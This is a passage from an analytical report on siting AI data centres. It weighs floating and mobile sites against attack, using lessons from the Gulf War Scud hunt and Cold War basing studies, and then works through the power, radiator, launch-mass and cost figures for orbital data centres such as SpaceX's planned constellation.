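A group of moored barges could host a frontier training run. Twenty of Samsung's 50-megawatt units, or five of its 200-megawatt units, would provide a gigawatt, and short fiber links along the quay could connect them as tightly as buildings on a campus. Each 50-megawatt unit would hold about 18,500 chips, enough for four copies of a model if each copy needs 4,000. Technicians could replace parts every day. Nobody has built a unit of this size, but the remaining problems look like ordinary engineering. A shipyard that delivers in a year would also avoid the long construction time that is a drawback of bunkers.

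But such a campus would be no harder to find than one on land, and it would still need the shore for power and data. It might also lose more to a single hit. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) estimates that 100 megawatts of computers and their buildings cost $3.8 billion at that data center in New York State. At that rate, each 50-megawatt hull would hold about $1.9 billion of equipment, and a hole below the waterline could ruin all of it.

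A ship at sea is harder to include in a training run because it has no fiber, and even low-communication training needs a fast link. A model with two trillion weights takes up 32,000 gigabits. If a ship sent its changes to the others after every 500 five-second steps, it would have to average about 13 gigabits a second to finish before the next exchange. With a 200-megabit satellite link, one exchange would take 44 hours. The ship would need 64 such links, or it would have to compress its changes much more heavily or send them far less often, which could make the model worse. A government that owned a satellite network might be able to supply enough bandwidth. A gigawatt run would still have to be split across 20 ships, which would reduce the model's quality.

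Inference transfers very little data by comparison. A ship that generated a million words a second would send out about 50 megabits a second, which one satellite link could carry. Inference therefore suits single containers and Mocean's floats, which would each hold about 185 chips. Neither could hold a training copy of a frontier model. An Aikido platform, with 3,700 to 4,400 chips, might just hold one, but training would pause when the wind dropped.

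If an owner parked enough containers together and joined them with fiber, as Google did with its 45, they could train a large model. But 1,000 linked containers and their generators would have to stay in one place until the training run ended. Containers that are spread out are more useful for jobs that tolerate delay, such as generating the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning.

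Floating and containerized data centers could also help an owner recover from an attack. New buildings take years, while containers and finished ships can arrive in days or weeks if a site has power for them. The chips are the expensive part of keeping such units in reserve. At about $30 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware, 50 megawatts of spare chips would cost $1.5 billion and fall further behind newer ones every year. Using the chips for inference in normal times and switching them to training after an attack would make more sense than leaving them idle, provided that customers could do without them.

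Power ships could also serve as a backup for data centers on land. If an attacker destroyed a coastal campus's substation but not its chips, three large power ships could restore a gigawatt, provided the owner had already built a connection at the quay and the attacker had not hit that too.

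## Whether movement defeats targeting

By the time a weapon arrives, a ship can be kilometers from where the attacker last saw it. For this to protect a data center, four things have to be true:

1. The attacker's information about its position goes out of date before the weapon arrives.
2. The data center moves far enough in the meantime for the weapon to miss.
3. The weapon cannot correct its course in flight.
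4. The data center can keep computing while it moves.

The argument applies mainly to ships with their own power plants, since moored barges stay put and moving trucks can run only small computers.

### How quickly a position goes out of date

Suppose an attacker sees a ship and then loses sight of it. If the ship travels at speed v for a time t in an unknown direction, it is somewhere inside a circle with an area of

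π(vt)²

Location uncertainty is the area a ship could have reached since it was last seen. At 20 knots (about 37 kilometers an hour), that area is 120 square kilometers after 10 minutes and 4,300 after an hour. It grows with the square of both speed and time, so doubling either one quadruples the area. The table compares the ship with a barge under tow, whose top speed the Department of Defense put at about nine knots, and a platform drifting on a one-knot current.

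| | After 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at 20 knots | 120 km² | 1,075 km² | 4,300 km² | 69,000 km² |
| Barge at 9 knots | 24 km² | 218 km² | 870 km² | 14,000 km² |
| Platform drifting at 1 knot | 0.3 km² | 2.7 km² | 11 km² | 170 km² |
| Moored barge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula assumes that the target could go in any direction. A barge on a river can only go upstream or downstream, so after half an hour it is somewhere on a 17-kilometer stretch of water. A truck that has to stay on one road has the same problem. (A satellite is far faster than either, but its path is predictable, so the formula does not apply to it.)

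Higher speed also takes much more fuel. The fast container ship that OTA used for its cost estimates in *Surface Ship Basing of MX* burned 34 tons a day at 12 knots and 614 tons at 33 knots. At the higher speed, the circle would have about 7.6 times the area, but the ship would burn 18 times as much fuel per day. A 50-megawatt data center would need about 300 tonnes of fuel a day for its computers and cooling, in addition to the fuel for moving the ship.

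### Surveillance and homing weapons

The circle grows only while the target is out of view. If a satellite, an aircraft or another ship keeps the target in view until the weapon arrives, t is close to zero and the target's speed hardly matters.

The simplest way to keep a ship in view is to follow it. OTA calculated that the Soviet Union would have needed about 1.4 to 1.8 vessels to follow each missile ship, allowing for travel, repairs and waiting outside ports. At that ratio, a rival would need 28 to 36 vessels to follow twenty 50-megawatt ships, which together would carry a gigawatt of computing. A large navy could supply that many if it made the task a priority.

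Satellites leave gaps between passes. OTA estimated in 1981 that three satellites with a wide enough view would see the whole Atlantic every three to four hours. In that time, a 20-knot ship could move anywhere within an area of 39,000 to 69,000 square kilometers. Governments and companies have since put many more satellites over the oceans. A half-hour gap would reduce the area to 1,075 square kilometers.

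A homing weapon carries its own sensor, so it only has to get close enough to detect the ship. A 20-knot ship travels at most 18.5 kilometers in half an hour. If the weapon's sensor can detect a ship 20 kilometers away, a weapon that reaches the ship's last known position half an hour after the ship was located would still be able to find it. Updates on the ship's position during the flight would further reduce its chance of escape. The weapon could still home in on the wrong ship in a crowded sea lane, or on a decoy.

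An attacker that has lost a ship can also search for it again. OTA imagined a drone looking for a missile ship that was fleeing at 30 knots. The drone could search about 3,400 square kilometers an hour. If it took off half an hour after the ship escaped, it would need about 45 minutes to search the circle, which would by then be six times as large. In general, a searcher that covers an area S each hour can catch up with the growing circle only if it starts within

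S ÷ (4πv²)

hours of the last sighting. OTA's drone would have to start within about five minutes. (OTA thought 15 would be soon enough, which looks optimistic if the ship kept running.) But an aircraft that could search 100,000 square kilometers an hour for a 20-knot ship would have almost six hours. A ship's chance of staying lost therefore depends much more on how well the attacker can search than on its own speed.

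### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds

The best evidence that mobile targets can survive comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq used trucks to launch Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The coalition had overwhelming control of the air and badly wanted to stop the attacks, because it feared that Israel would retaliate and that its Arab members would then leave.

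A RAND study, *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, describes the hunt for Iraq's mobile missile launchers. American planners believed Iraq had 36, probably an underestimate. The Iraqis had hidden the launchers before the bombing began. Crews had cut the time needed to set up and fire a missile from as long as 90 minutes to less than 30. They also used lifelike decoys and parked beneath highway underpasses. The western search area alone covered 29,000 square miles.

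Soldiers could see a launch's fireball from 30 miles away, so the coalition often learned where a launcher had just been, but by then the crew was leaving. A launcher could move five miles in ten minutes, according to Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, and an aircraft might then have to search 78 square miles, the area of a circle with a five-mile radius.

Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* reports that coalition aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets in the Gulf War. Pilots on patrol saw mobile launchers 42 times but could aim well enough to release weapons only eight times. According to Time magazine, American commanders announced during the war that they had destroyed 16 mobile launchers. The Pentagon's Gulf War Air Power Survey later found "no indisputable proof" that aircraft had destroyed any. UN inspectors concluded that many of the supposed launchers had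 been fuel trucks or similar vehicles. Iraq still had 19 mobile launchers after the war by one count and ten by another.

The hunt may still have reduced Iraq's rate of fire. Iraq launched 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day. A military account on GulfLINK (1996), a US Department of Defense archive, attributes the drop to the intensity of the hunt. The RAND study gives reasons to doubt this, at least for the British and American special forces who searched on the ground. They worked only in the west, where Iraq fired at Israel, but after the first week Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia from the south at about the same rate. Launches also increased in the last week of the war.

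The launchers' survival suggests that a mobile data center might also survive, but their lower rate of fire suggests that it could get much less work done. Iraq could still frighten Israel with a third as many missiles, but if a training run's working time fell by the same proportion, a 100-day run would take more than 300 days.

The war with Iran in 2026 is weaker evidence. American intelligence estimated in November that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of what it had before the war, according to a Hebrew report on the Israeli news site ynet (Ben Ari, 2026). The estimate includes missiles in storage as well as those ready to launch (*Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, The Jerusalem Post), so it doesn't show how many survived because they were on the move.

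### Trucks and ships as targets

Truck supply lines have survived heavy bombing when a few trucks could carry enough. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnam's forces in the south. From late 1968, its aircraft flew as many as 450 sorties a day. Estimates of the supplies those forces needed ranged from 15 tons a day, excluding food, to 60 tons, and one analyst thought 15 trucks could carry them.

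The daily diesel for a 50-megawatt data center on trucks would weigh at least five times what those estimates allowed for an army. The tankers would all have to go to the same place, so a rival could find the data center by following one of them.

Fuel is less of a problem for ships, but they have nothing to hide behind, and weak attackers have recently hit them while they were moving. In April 2022 two Ukrainian missiles fired from the shore sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which carried its own air defenses. From November 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea with missiles, drones and explosive boats, and had sunk four by the summer of 2025.

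The Houthi attacks on merchant ships are good evidence that movement alone does not protect a ship. They are weaker evidence about ships that try to hide, because merchant ships normally broadcast their positions and the Houthis were attacking a narrow route. Most of the ships survived, but a freighter with a hole in its side can often still deliver its cargo, while a data center that loses its generators or cooling pumps has to stop working.

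### Do modern sensors make movement useless?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that technology is making nuclear forces much easier to destroy. They summarize the paper in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States have traditionally protected their missiles by hardening them, hiding them or building a lot of them. Lieber and Press calculate that improved missile accuracy has raised an American submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent now.

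They think hiding is also getting harder, and they compare the present with the Scud hunt. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors. It collects more kinds of signals more continuously, and it processes the data and sends it to commanders faster. Each improvement shortens the time between a sighting and an attack, which is t in the formula.

Lieber and Press write that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge" and that the strongest countries should still be able to protect theirs, but they expect weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle.

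Their critics reply that the owners of mobile missiles also adapt. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the search for them as evolving together, with each side responding to the other's advances. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) found that forces in Iraq and Kosovo had hidden effectively by moving in small groups, mixing with civilian traffic and using towns and woods for cover. Those examples are decades old and come from land, where there is far more cover than at sea.

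Movement can also give a target away. A mobile missile travels with guards, support vehicles and sometimes a separate warhead crew, and they all have to communicate with one another. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that a rival can monitor those communications and follow the vehicles with drones, satellites or hacked security cameras.

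Which side is right about nuclear missiles matters less for data centers. Disarming a nuclear power requires finding its whole fleet at once, but disrupting a training run does not, so sensors too unreliable for a nuclear first strike might be good enough for attacking data centers.

Decoys are probably the owner's most promising defense. The chips on a 50-megawatt ship would cost about $1.5 billion, so a similar ship without them would cost much less. To look convincing, a decoy would have to burn as much fuel as the real ship, which at 80 cents a liter is about $290,000 a day, or $29 million for a 100-day run. An owner could run several decoys for each real ship at a small fraction of the cost of its chips. This would make the "identify" step of the targeting chain harder, even if the attacker could see every ship all the time. Decoys would fail if the attacker watched the chips go aboard.

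### What a working data center gives away

A data center at sea would produce several kinds of evidence for as long as it was working.

The power plant of a 50-megawatt data center would produce about as much heat and exhaust as the engine of a very large container ship. That would look normal on a ship crossing an ocean quickly, but odd on one moving slowly or going in circles, which a ship would have to do to save fuel or stay in a remote area.

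OTA expected the Soviet Union to catalog the world's merchant ships by their shape, sound, wake, and radar and infrared signatures. Once a sensor could match a ship to this "fingerprint", it could track the ship without a clear picture of it. A data center ship could copy the missile ships' disguises, but converting it would take about a year in a shipyard, and thousands of chips would then arrive at the dock, so a rival could identify the ship and record its fingerprint before it first went to sea.

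A 50-megawatt data center ship without a nuclear reactor would have to refuel about once a month. A rival could follow a tanker to the ship at sea or wait for it in port.

**Data traffic.** OTA proposed that missile ships report to headquarters through a five-inch dish antenna aimed at satellites in high orbits. The beam would be so narrow that an enemy would be unlikely to intercept it. A data center ship could also use narrow beams, but it would need them almost constantly if it was training a model together with other ships. The satellite network would also have to know roughly where the ship was to keep the connection, so a rival with a spy or hacker inside the network might be able to find the ship without searching the ocean.

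A ship that doesn't report its position can also attract suspicion. Merchant ships usually reported theirs to shore about once a day, according to OTA, so missile ships might have had to send false reports to pass for ordinary vessels.

A data center could make itself harder to detect by saving a checkpoint and shutting down its chips until the danger had passed. That would help against a rival that searched only occasionally. But the data center could not train while shut down, whereas Scud crews could hide under bridges for most of the war and still do their job in the half hour it took to fire.

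### Why submarines are different

Missile submarines are mobile too, but speed adds little to their safety. The small submarines that the Department of Defense studied for the MX missile would have patrolled at three to six knots. An hour after being located, a submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere within an area of about 270 square kilometers, a sixteenth of the area for a ship at 20 knots.

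Submarines are hard to attack because the attacker rarely gets a first sighting, so it usually has no known position from which to estimate where the submarine could be. Seawater blocks light and radar. A submarine on patrol avoids other ships, as OTA notes in *Small Submarine Basing of MX*, and it can receive orders by radio without replying. Even so, Lieber and Press write that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

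A data center inside a submarine would lose much of this protection. It would have to come near the surface and raise an antenna, or trail one, to exchange large amounts of data with other sites. A submarine could avoid that by training a model alone and bringing the weights back to port, but its pumps and power plant would have to run hard for months, making noise that missile submarines take care to avoid. One submarine would also be too small for a frontier training run.

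## Orbital data centers: power, heat and launch

An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry AI chips and run on their own solar power. It would need neither the fuel deliveries that limit a ship nor the power cable that a seabed site depends on. It would also avoid two of the problems that Hendrycks and colleagues see in bunkers, limited room to expand and rock that traps heat. But a satellite can shed heat only by radiating it, and rockets have to carry every part of the data center into orbit.

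Most companies that want to build orbital data centers are looking for electricity. According to Forethought, a new data center can wait five years for a grid connection in many parts of the United States. Governments may have other motives. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, lists "strategic resilience" as an advantage alongside solar power, though it forecasts that orbital data centers will cost more than ground-based ones in the near term.

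### Near-constant sunlight

A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet about 16 times a day. According to the consulting firm BCG, a satellite in most such orbits spends roughly a third of each trip in Earth's shadow, where a data center would need batteries to keep its chips running. Over five years the batteries would charge and discharge nearly 30,000 times. BCG estimates that AI work would require five to ten times the capacity of today's space-grade cells.

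A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids most of this. The satellite passes near the poles and crosses the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time, so it follows the line between day and night and the Sun is always off to one side. The pull of Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At the right altitude and tilt, the plane turns about one degree a day, matching Earth's movement around the Sun.

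Forethought assumes that panels in this orbit deliver their full power 95 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for a good solar farm on land. It estimates that a panel in orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground.

### What companies have built and what they plan

The hardware in orbit is tiny compared with the plans. Starcloud, an American startup, launched a 60-kilogram test satellite in 2025 with a single Nvidia H100 chip, which draws about 0.7 kilowatts. In China, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab are building the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which had 12 working satellites by May 2026 and had run Qwen3, an Alibaba AI model, in orbit. NSDPI describes Three-Body as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy.

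Shi and Christensen (2026) compiled the known plans for orbital data centers in *To ODC or not to ODC*, written for the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with the safe use of space. The table lists the main plans, with progress as of May 2026 for every project except SpaceX's. None of the other American companies had won approval by late November.

| Project | Satellites planned | Planned orbit | Progress |
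|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind (US) | Up to 1 million | 500–1,002 km | Approved November 2026, first launches planned for 2027 |
| Starcloud (US) | 88,000 | 600–850 km, dawn-dusk | One test satellite in orbit |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise (US) | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km, sun-synchronous | Applied for approval |
| Cowboy Space, Stampede (US) | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km, dawn-dusk | Applied for approval |
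| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, Three-Body (China) | 2,800 | 500–1,000 km | 12 satellites in orbit |
| Google and Planet, Project Suncatcher (US) | 81 | About 650 km, dawn-dusk | Published a reference design |
| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology (China) | 16 | 700–800 km, dawn-dusk | Announced |

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. Its satellites would carry Google's own AI chips and fly a kilometer or less apart so that lasers could connect them at high speed. A research paper describes a cluster of 81 satellites, but Google may build something different.

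Starcloud's long-term design is a single station. Rockets would carry up modules of about 40 megawatts each, which would be attached to a central spine next to a huge solar array, so 25 modules would make a gigawatt. Forethought judges this design further from what companies can now build and launch than a fleet of separate satellites. It also found Starcloud's published cost estimates too optimistic.

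Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, had never operated a satellite of its own when Shi and Christensen wrote in May. SpaceX has far more experience, with more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). Nearly all of them are for its Starlink internet service. In February 2026 SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, so it now builds both rockets and frontier models.

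SpaceX applied for its million satellites on 30 January 2026, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The commission (FCC) licenses the radio frequencies that American satellites use. SpaceX asked for altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers, in sun-synchronous orbits and in orbits tilted 30 degrees from the equator. Satellites in the tilted orbits would pass through Earth's shadow, so they would need batteries or have to pause computing.

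The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. The satellites may fly no higher than 1,002 kilometers, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines. The FCC instead set loose deadlines, requiring one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The Secure World Foundation had raised concerns about pollution from launches and from satellites burning up, and the American Astronomical Society about the night sky. The FCC replied that the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

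Approval is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX can build the system. The company unveiled its first design, AI1, in June. The satellite would supply its computers with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, according to *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* (Kenney, 2026). Musk compared its computers to one rack of Nvidia's GB300 system, which needs about 140 kilowatts on Earth. The satellite can take chips from any manufacturer, partly because SpaceX cannot get enough of them, according to the company.

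SpaceX has since moved up its schedule. Its stock market filing, the *S-1/A* (2026), put the first launches "as early as 2028", but in September its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, gave the date as 2027, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs SpaceX's competitor OpenAI, has questioned whether Starmind could add a meaningful amount of AI computing.

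### Solar panels for a gigawatt

Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square meter. Forethought assumes ordinary silicon cells that turn 20 percent of this into electricity. Gaps between cells, wiring losses and heat reduce the output further, and Forethought estimates these losses from SpaceX's newest internet satellite, the Starlink V3. The satellite's 257-square-meter array produces 50.4 kilowatts, or 196 watts per square meter.

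Panels also wear out. Forethought assumes that radiation reduces their output by 8 percent a year, which leaves 66 percent after five years, the expected life of the satellite. To supply one kilowatt continuously until the end, the owner has to launch

1 ÷ (0.66 × 0.95) = 1.6 kilowatts

of new panels. A gigawatt of computing would need 1.6 gigawatts of panels. At 196 watts per square meter, they would cover about 8 square kilometers, more than twice the area of Central Park in New York.

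SpaceX expects to need less panel area. It says AI1's panels will produce 250 watts per square meter, so a 150-kilowatt array would measure 600 square meters, and enough satellites for a gigawatt would carry 5 square kilometers of panels. Part of the reduction comes from a smaller safety margin. If the panels aged as quickly as Forethought assumes, their output would fall below 120 kilowatts in less than three years. That might matter little if enough chips had failed by then to reduce the demand for power.

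### Shedding heat by radiation alone

Air or water carries heat away from a data center on Earth. A satellite has to pump its heat into large flat panels, called radiators, which give it off as infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law describes how much each square meter of surface gives off:

P = εσT⁴

ε, between 0 and 1, measures how well the surface emits infrared, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). Heat loss rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a slightly warmer radiator can be much smaller.

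A flat panel radiates from both sides, but it also absorbs some sunlight and some heat from Earth. Forethought subtracts these:

heat shed per square meter = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(AS + σE⁴)

The first term subtracted is direct sunlight, where S is its strength (1,366 watts per square meter) and α is the share the white coating absorbs (0.09). The second is heat from Earth, which fills about a quarter of the radiator's view (F = 0.25), reflects 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it (A = 0.3) and radiates as if its temperature were 253 kelvin (E). At 20 degrees Celsius, with ε at 0.92, the panel emits 770 watts per square meter and absorbs 137, for a net loss of 633 watts per square meter.

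| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter | Radiator area for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 633 W | 1.6 km² |
| 40°C | 866 W | 1.2 km² |
| 80°C | 1,485 W | 0.7 km² |

The last row isn't achievable without extra machinery. AI chips automatically slow down at about 83 to 85 degrees, and their cooling liquid has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chips. Forethought therefore puts the practical limit for the liquid at 40 to 60 degrees.

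The formula makes a small error by applying the coating's 9 percent absorption of sunlight to heat from Earth as well. That heat is infrared, and a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, so the share should be about 92 percent. With this correction, the 20-degree panel sheds about 585 watts per square meter, and a gigawatt needs 1.7 square kilometers instead of 1.6. Turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun could more than make up the difference by removing 123 watts per square meter of absorbed sunlight.

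BCG estimates that a 100-kilowatt satellite needs a much larger radiator, roughly 400 square meters, compared with 158 by Forethought's formula at 20 degrees. At BCG's rate, a gigawatt would need 4 square kilometers. BCG doesn't show its calculation, but the formula gives almost exactly 400 square meters for a 20-degree panel that radiates from only one side. Such a panel emits 385 watts per square meter and absorbs 137, so it sheds a net 248. A two-sided panel at about −26 degrees would need the same area, but that is much colder than AI chips require.

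If BCG did count only one side, the disagreement is about design, not physics. One-sided radiators make sense when they are fixed to a satellite's body or the back of a solar panel, but a radiator that sticks out into space can radiate heat from both faces. BCG also expects lighter radiators to reduce the area by up to 30 percent and better cooling loops to cut it by another 40 percent. If the two savings multiply, the radiator shrinks to 168 square meters, close to Forethought's figure.

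AI1 would have 110 square meters of radiators for its 120 kilowatts, less than either estimate, so the radiators would have to run hot. By Forethought's formula, they would average about 56 degrees with one face to the Sun and around 50 edge-on to it. Both temperatures are near the top of the practical range. At the 150-kilowatt peak, the radiators would have to reach roughly 70 degrees, so SpaceX may need to slow the chips at times or let the liquid run warmer than Forethought thinks practical.

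In March 2026 Musk dismissed the "bizarre debate about radiators in space" and pointed out that SpaceX already had 10,000 satellites shedding heat. This experience is relevant, but the Starlink V3 solar array produces only about 50 kilowatts, and AI1 would have to shed more than twice that much as heat.

The radiators' weight is more uncertain than their area. The International Space Station's 1990s radiators shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Forethought expects 175 to 360 from thin carbon-fiber panels that run warmer. NASA's ground tests of carbon-fiber panels imply about 90 watts per kilogram for a whole system. Nobody has flown panels that perform as well as Forethought assumes at the size a data center would need. If such panels work, cooling would make up 2 to 5 percent of the cost of an orbital data center. If radiators did not improve on the 1990s design, launching them at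 $250 per kilogram would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $3 billion for cooling a gigawatt on Earth.

### How many satellites and how many rockets

A gigawatt of computing would take about 8,300 AI1 satellites, each 70 to 75 meters long when unfolded and supplying 120 kilowatts. That is about three-quarters as many satellites as SpaceX now has in orbit. SpaceX launched around 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025. At that rate, launching the AI1 satellites would take more than three years, and by then the first ones would be past the middle of their five-year lives. Maintaining a gigawatt would then take about 1,700 new satellites a year. The full million satellites would supply 120 gigawatts.

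The weight is harder to estimate, and it matters more because the cost of a launch depends on it. Forethought's most cautious scenario implies about 44,000 tonnes per gigawatt, since 5,700 tonnes of radiators make up 13 percent of the total. BCG estimates that launching a gigawatt at today's prices would cost $30 billion, which implies 20,000 tonnes. SpaceX says AI1 will produce 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies 14,000 to 18,000 tonnes, depending on whether it means average or peak power. The table assumes that Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing, carries 150 tonnes per launch.

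| Source of the weight | Tonnes per gigawatt | Starship flights | Launch cost at $1,500 per kg | At $100 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, cautious scenario | 44,000 | 290 | $66 billion | $4.4 billion |
| BCG | 20,000 | 133 | $30 billion | $2 billion |
| SpaceX, AI1 | 14,000–18,000 | 95–119 | $21–27 billion | $1.4–1.8 billion |

By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total. Even by SpaceX's own figures for AI1, one gigawatt of orbital data centers would weigh about twice that.

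AI1's weight looks ambitiously low. At 70 kilowatts of peak power per tonne, the whole satellite would weigh about 2.1 tonnes. Panels like those on the Starlink V3 would weigh 1.65 tonnes and light radiators another 0.26, which leaves about 230 kilograms for the computers, the frame and the thrusters. The lightest panels that Forethought considers feasible weigh about half as much, which would leave more than a tonne. So SpaceX probably needs much lighter panels than it flies today, unless the 70 kilowatts per tonne refers to only part of the satellite.

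### Starship

The cost of orbital data centers depends almost entirely on Starship. In its filing, SpaceX calls Starship "the key enabler" of the company's long-term growth. Starship's booster lifts a second stage, called the ship, which carries the cargo to orbit. Both are meant to return to the launch tower, where mechanical arms catch them so that they can fly again. Forethought estimates the cost of a flight by dividing the cost of building each part ($60 million for the booster and $30 million for the ship) by the number of times it flies, then adding the cost of operations and repairs.

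| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

A typical booster of SpaceX's current rocket, the Falcon 9, flies about 15 times, and the record is 33, so ten flights for a Starship booster seems modest. The ship is harder to reuse because it comes back from orbit much faster. Its underside gets hotter than 1,400 degrees Celsius, and Musk has previously called a reusable heat shield the biggest problem left.

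Starship has made progress since Forethought published its analysis in May 2026. It first reached orbit on 28 September, on its 14th test flight, and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, although an engine shut down early and SpaceX cut the mission short, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The 15th flight, on 13 November, released another 26. The launch tower then caught the ship for the first time as it came back from orbit, as PBS News' *SpaceX's Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) reports.

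SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster on the same flight but lost it. Xinhua reports that it came down in the Gulf of Mexico, while an Associated Press story carried by PBS News says it exploded shortly after liftoff. SpaceX had already caught boosters on earlier flights and flown one of them again. The table's third row requires each ship to fly ten times, and SpaceX has only just recovered its first ship from orbit. The next question is whether the heat shield can survive a second trip without expensive repairs.

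These are SpaceX's own costs, and a customer would pay more. Forethought estimates that competitors are at least three to five years behind Starship. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, and the company stopped working on a reusable upper stage in 2025. China's comparable rocket, the Long March 9, is due to first fly between 2030 and 2033. For some years, the United States may therefore be the only country that could put a gigawatt in orbit cheaply, and it would depend on SpaceX alone to do it.

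### When orbit would be cheaper

Forethought first compares the cost of power alone. Starlink-like panels that supply one continuous kilowatt cost about $1,198 and weigh 17.56 kilograms. On land, solar panels with batteries and a backup gas turbine cost about $5,590 per continuous kilowatt over five years. The two are equal when

1,198 + 17.56 × (launch cost per kilogram) = 5,590

which gives $250 per kilogram. At today's price of roughly $1,500, power in orbit would cost about five times as much as on land. At $100 it would cost about half as much.

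A complete data center also needs radiators, a frame and chips, all of which must be launched. Forethought estimated the cost of building a gigawatt of data center capacity and running it for five years in six scenarios, each of which includes $25.6 billion of computing hardware.

| Scenario | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On land, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On land, off the grid, solar and batteries | $42.5 billion |
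| On land, off the grid, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kg, slightly lighter equipment | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kg, much lighter equipment | $30.3 billion |

Orbital data centers therefore cost about the same as those on land once launch falls to around $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of the present price. The orbital scenarios include the extra launches and equipment needed to make up for failed chips. They leave out the replacement chips because Forethought assumes an owner on land would have to buy them too. At $100 the saving over the cheapest site on land is only 5 percent, well within the uncertainty of the estimate. Because chips cost the same everywhere, orbit could save at most about 30 percent, even if launches, panels and radiators were free.

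BCG is more pessimistic. It estimates that orbital data centers now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as data centers on land over 20 years, or $660 million to $750 million per megawatt compared with $230 million to $300 million. If launch costs fell by two-thirds and satellites became half as heavy, the ratio would fall to between 1.5 and 1.8, depending on how many satellites fail. If Starship worked as intended and the failure rate were 5 percent, the ratio would be 1.1.

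The main disagreement seems to be over chips. BCG estimates that an orbital data center costs $330 million to $375 million per megawatt. Chips make up about half of that, which is more than the total cost of a data center on land. Launches account for only a fifth, so orbit would still be about twice as expensive if launches were free. BCG must be assuming that the owner buys many more chips for orbit, presumably because a failure can mean abandoning a whole satellite. Forethought uses the same chip cost on land and in orbit. Nobody has run enough AI chips in orbit for long enough to know which assumption is better.

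SpaceX's own filing warns that orbital AI computing involves unproven technology and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to the excerpt in The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Elsewhere, SpaceX says that nobody has operated or tried to operate AI computing in orbit, and that failed parts could mean a permanent loss of capacity. It also expects its satellites to wear out before the computers inside them, so replacing a satellite could waste chips that still work. Securities law requires companies to list such risks, and lawyers tend to list every one they can think of, so the warnings are weak evidence that the project will fail. The claim that nobody has tried is true only at the scale of a data center, since Starcloud and Three-Body had already put AI chips or models in orbit.

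### How soon

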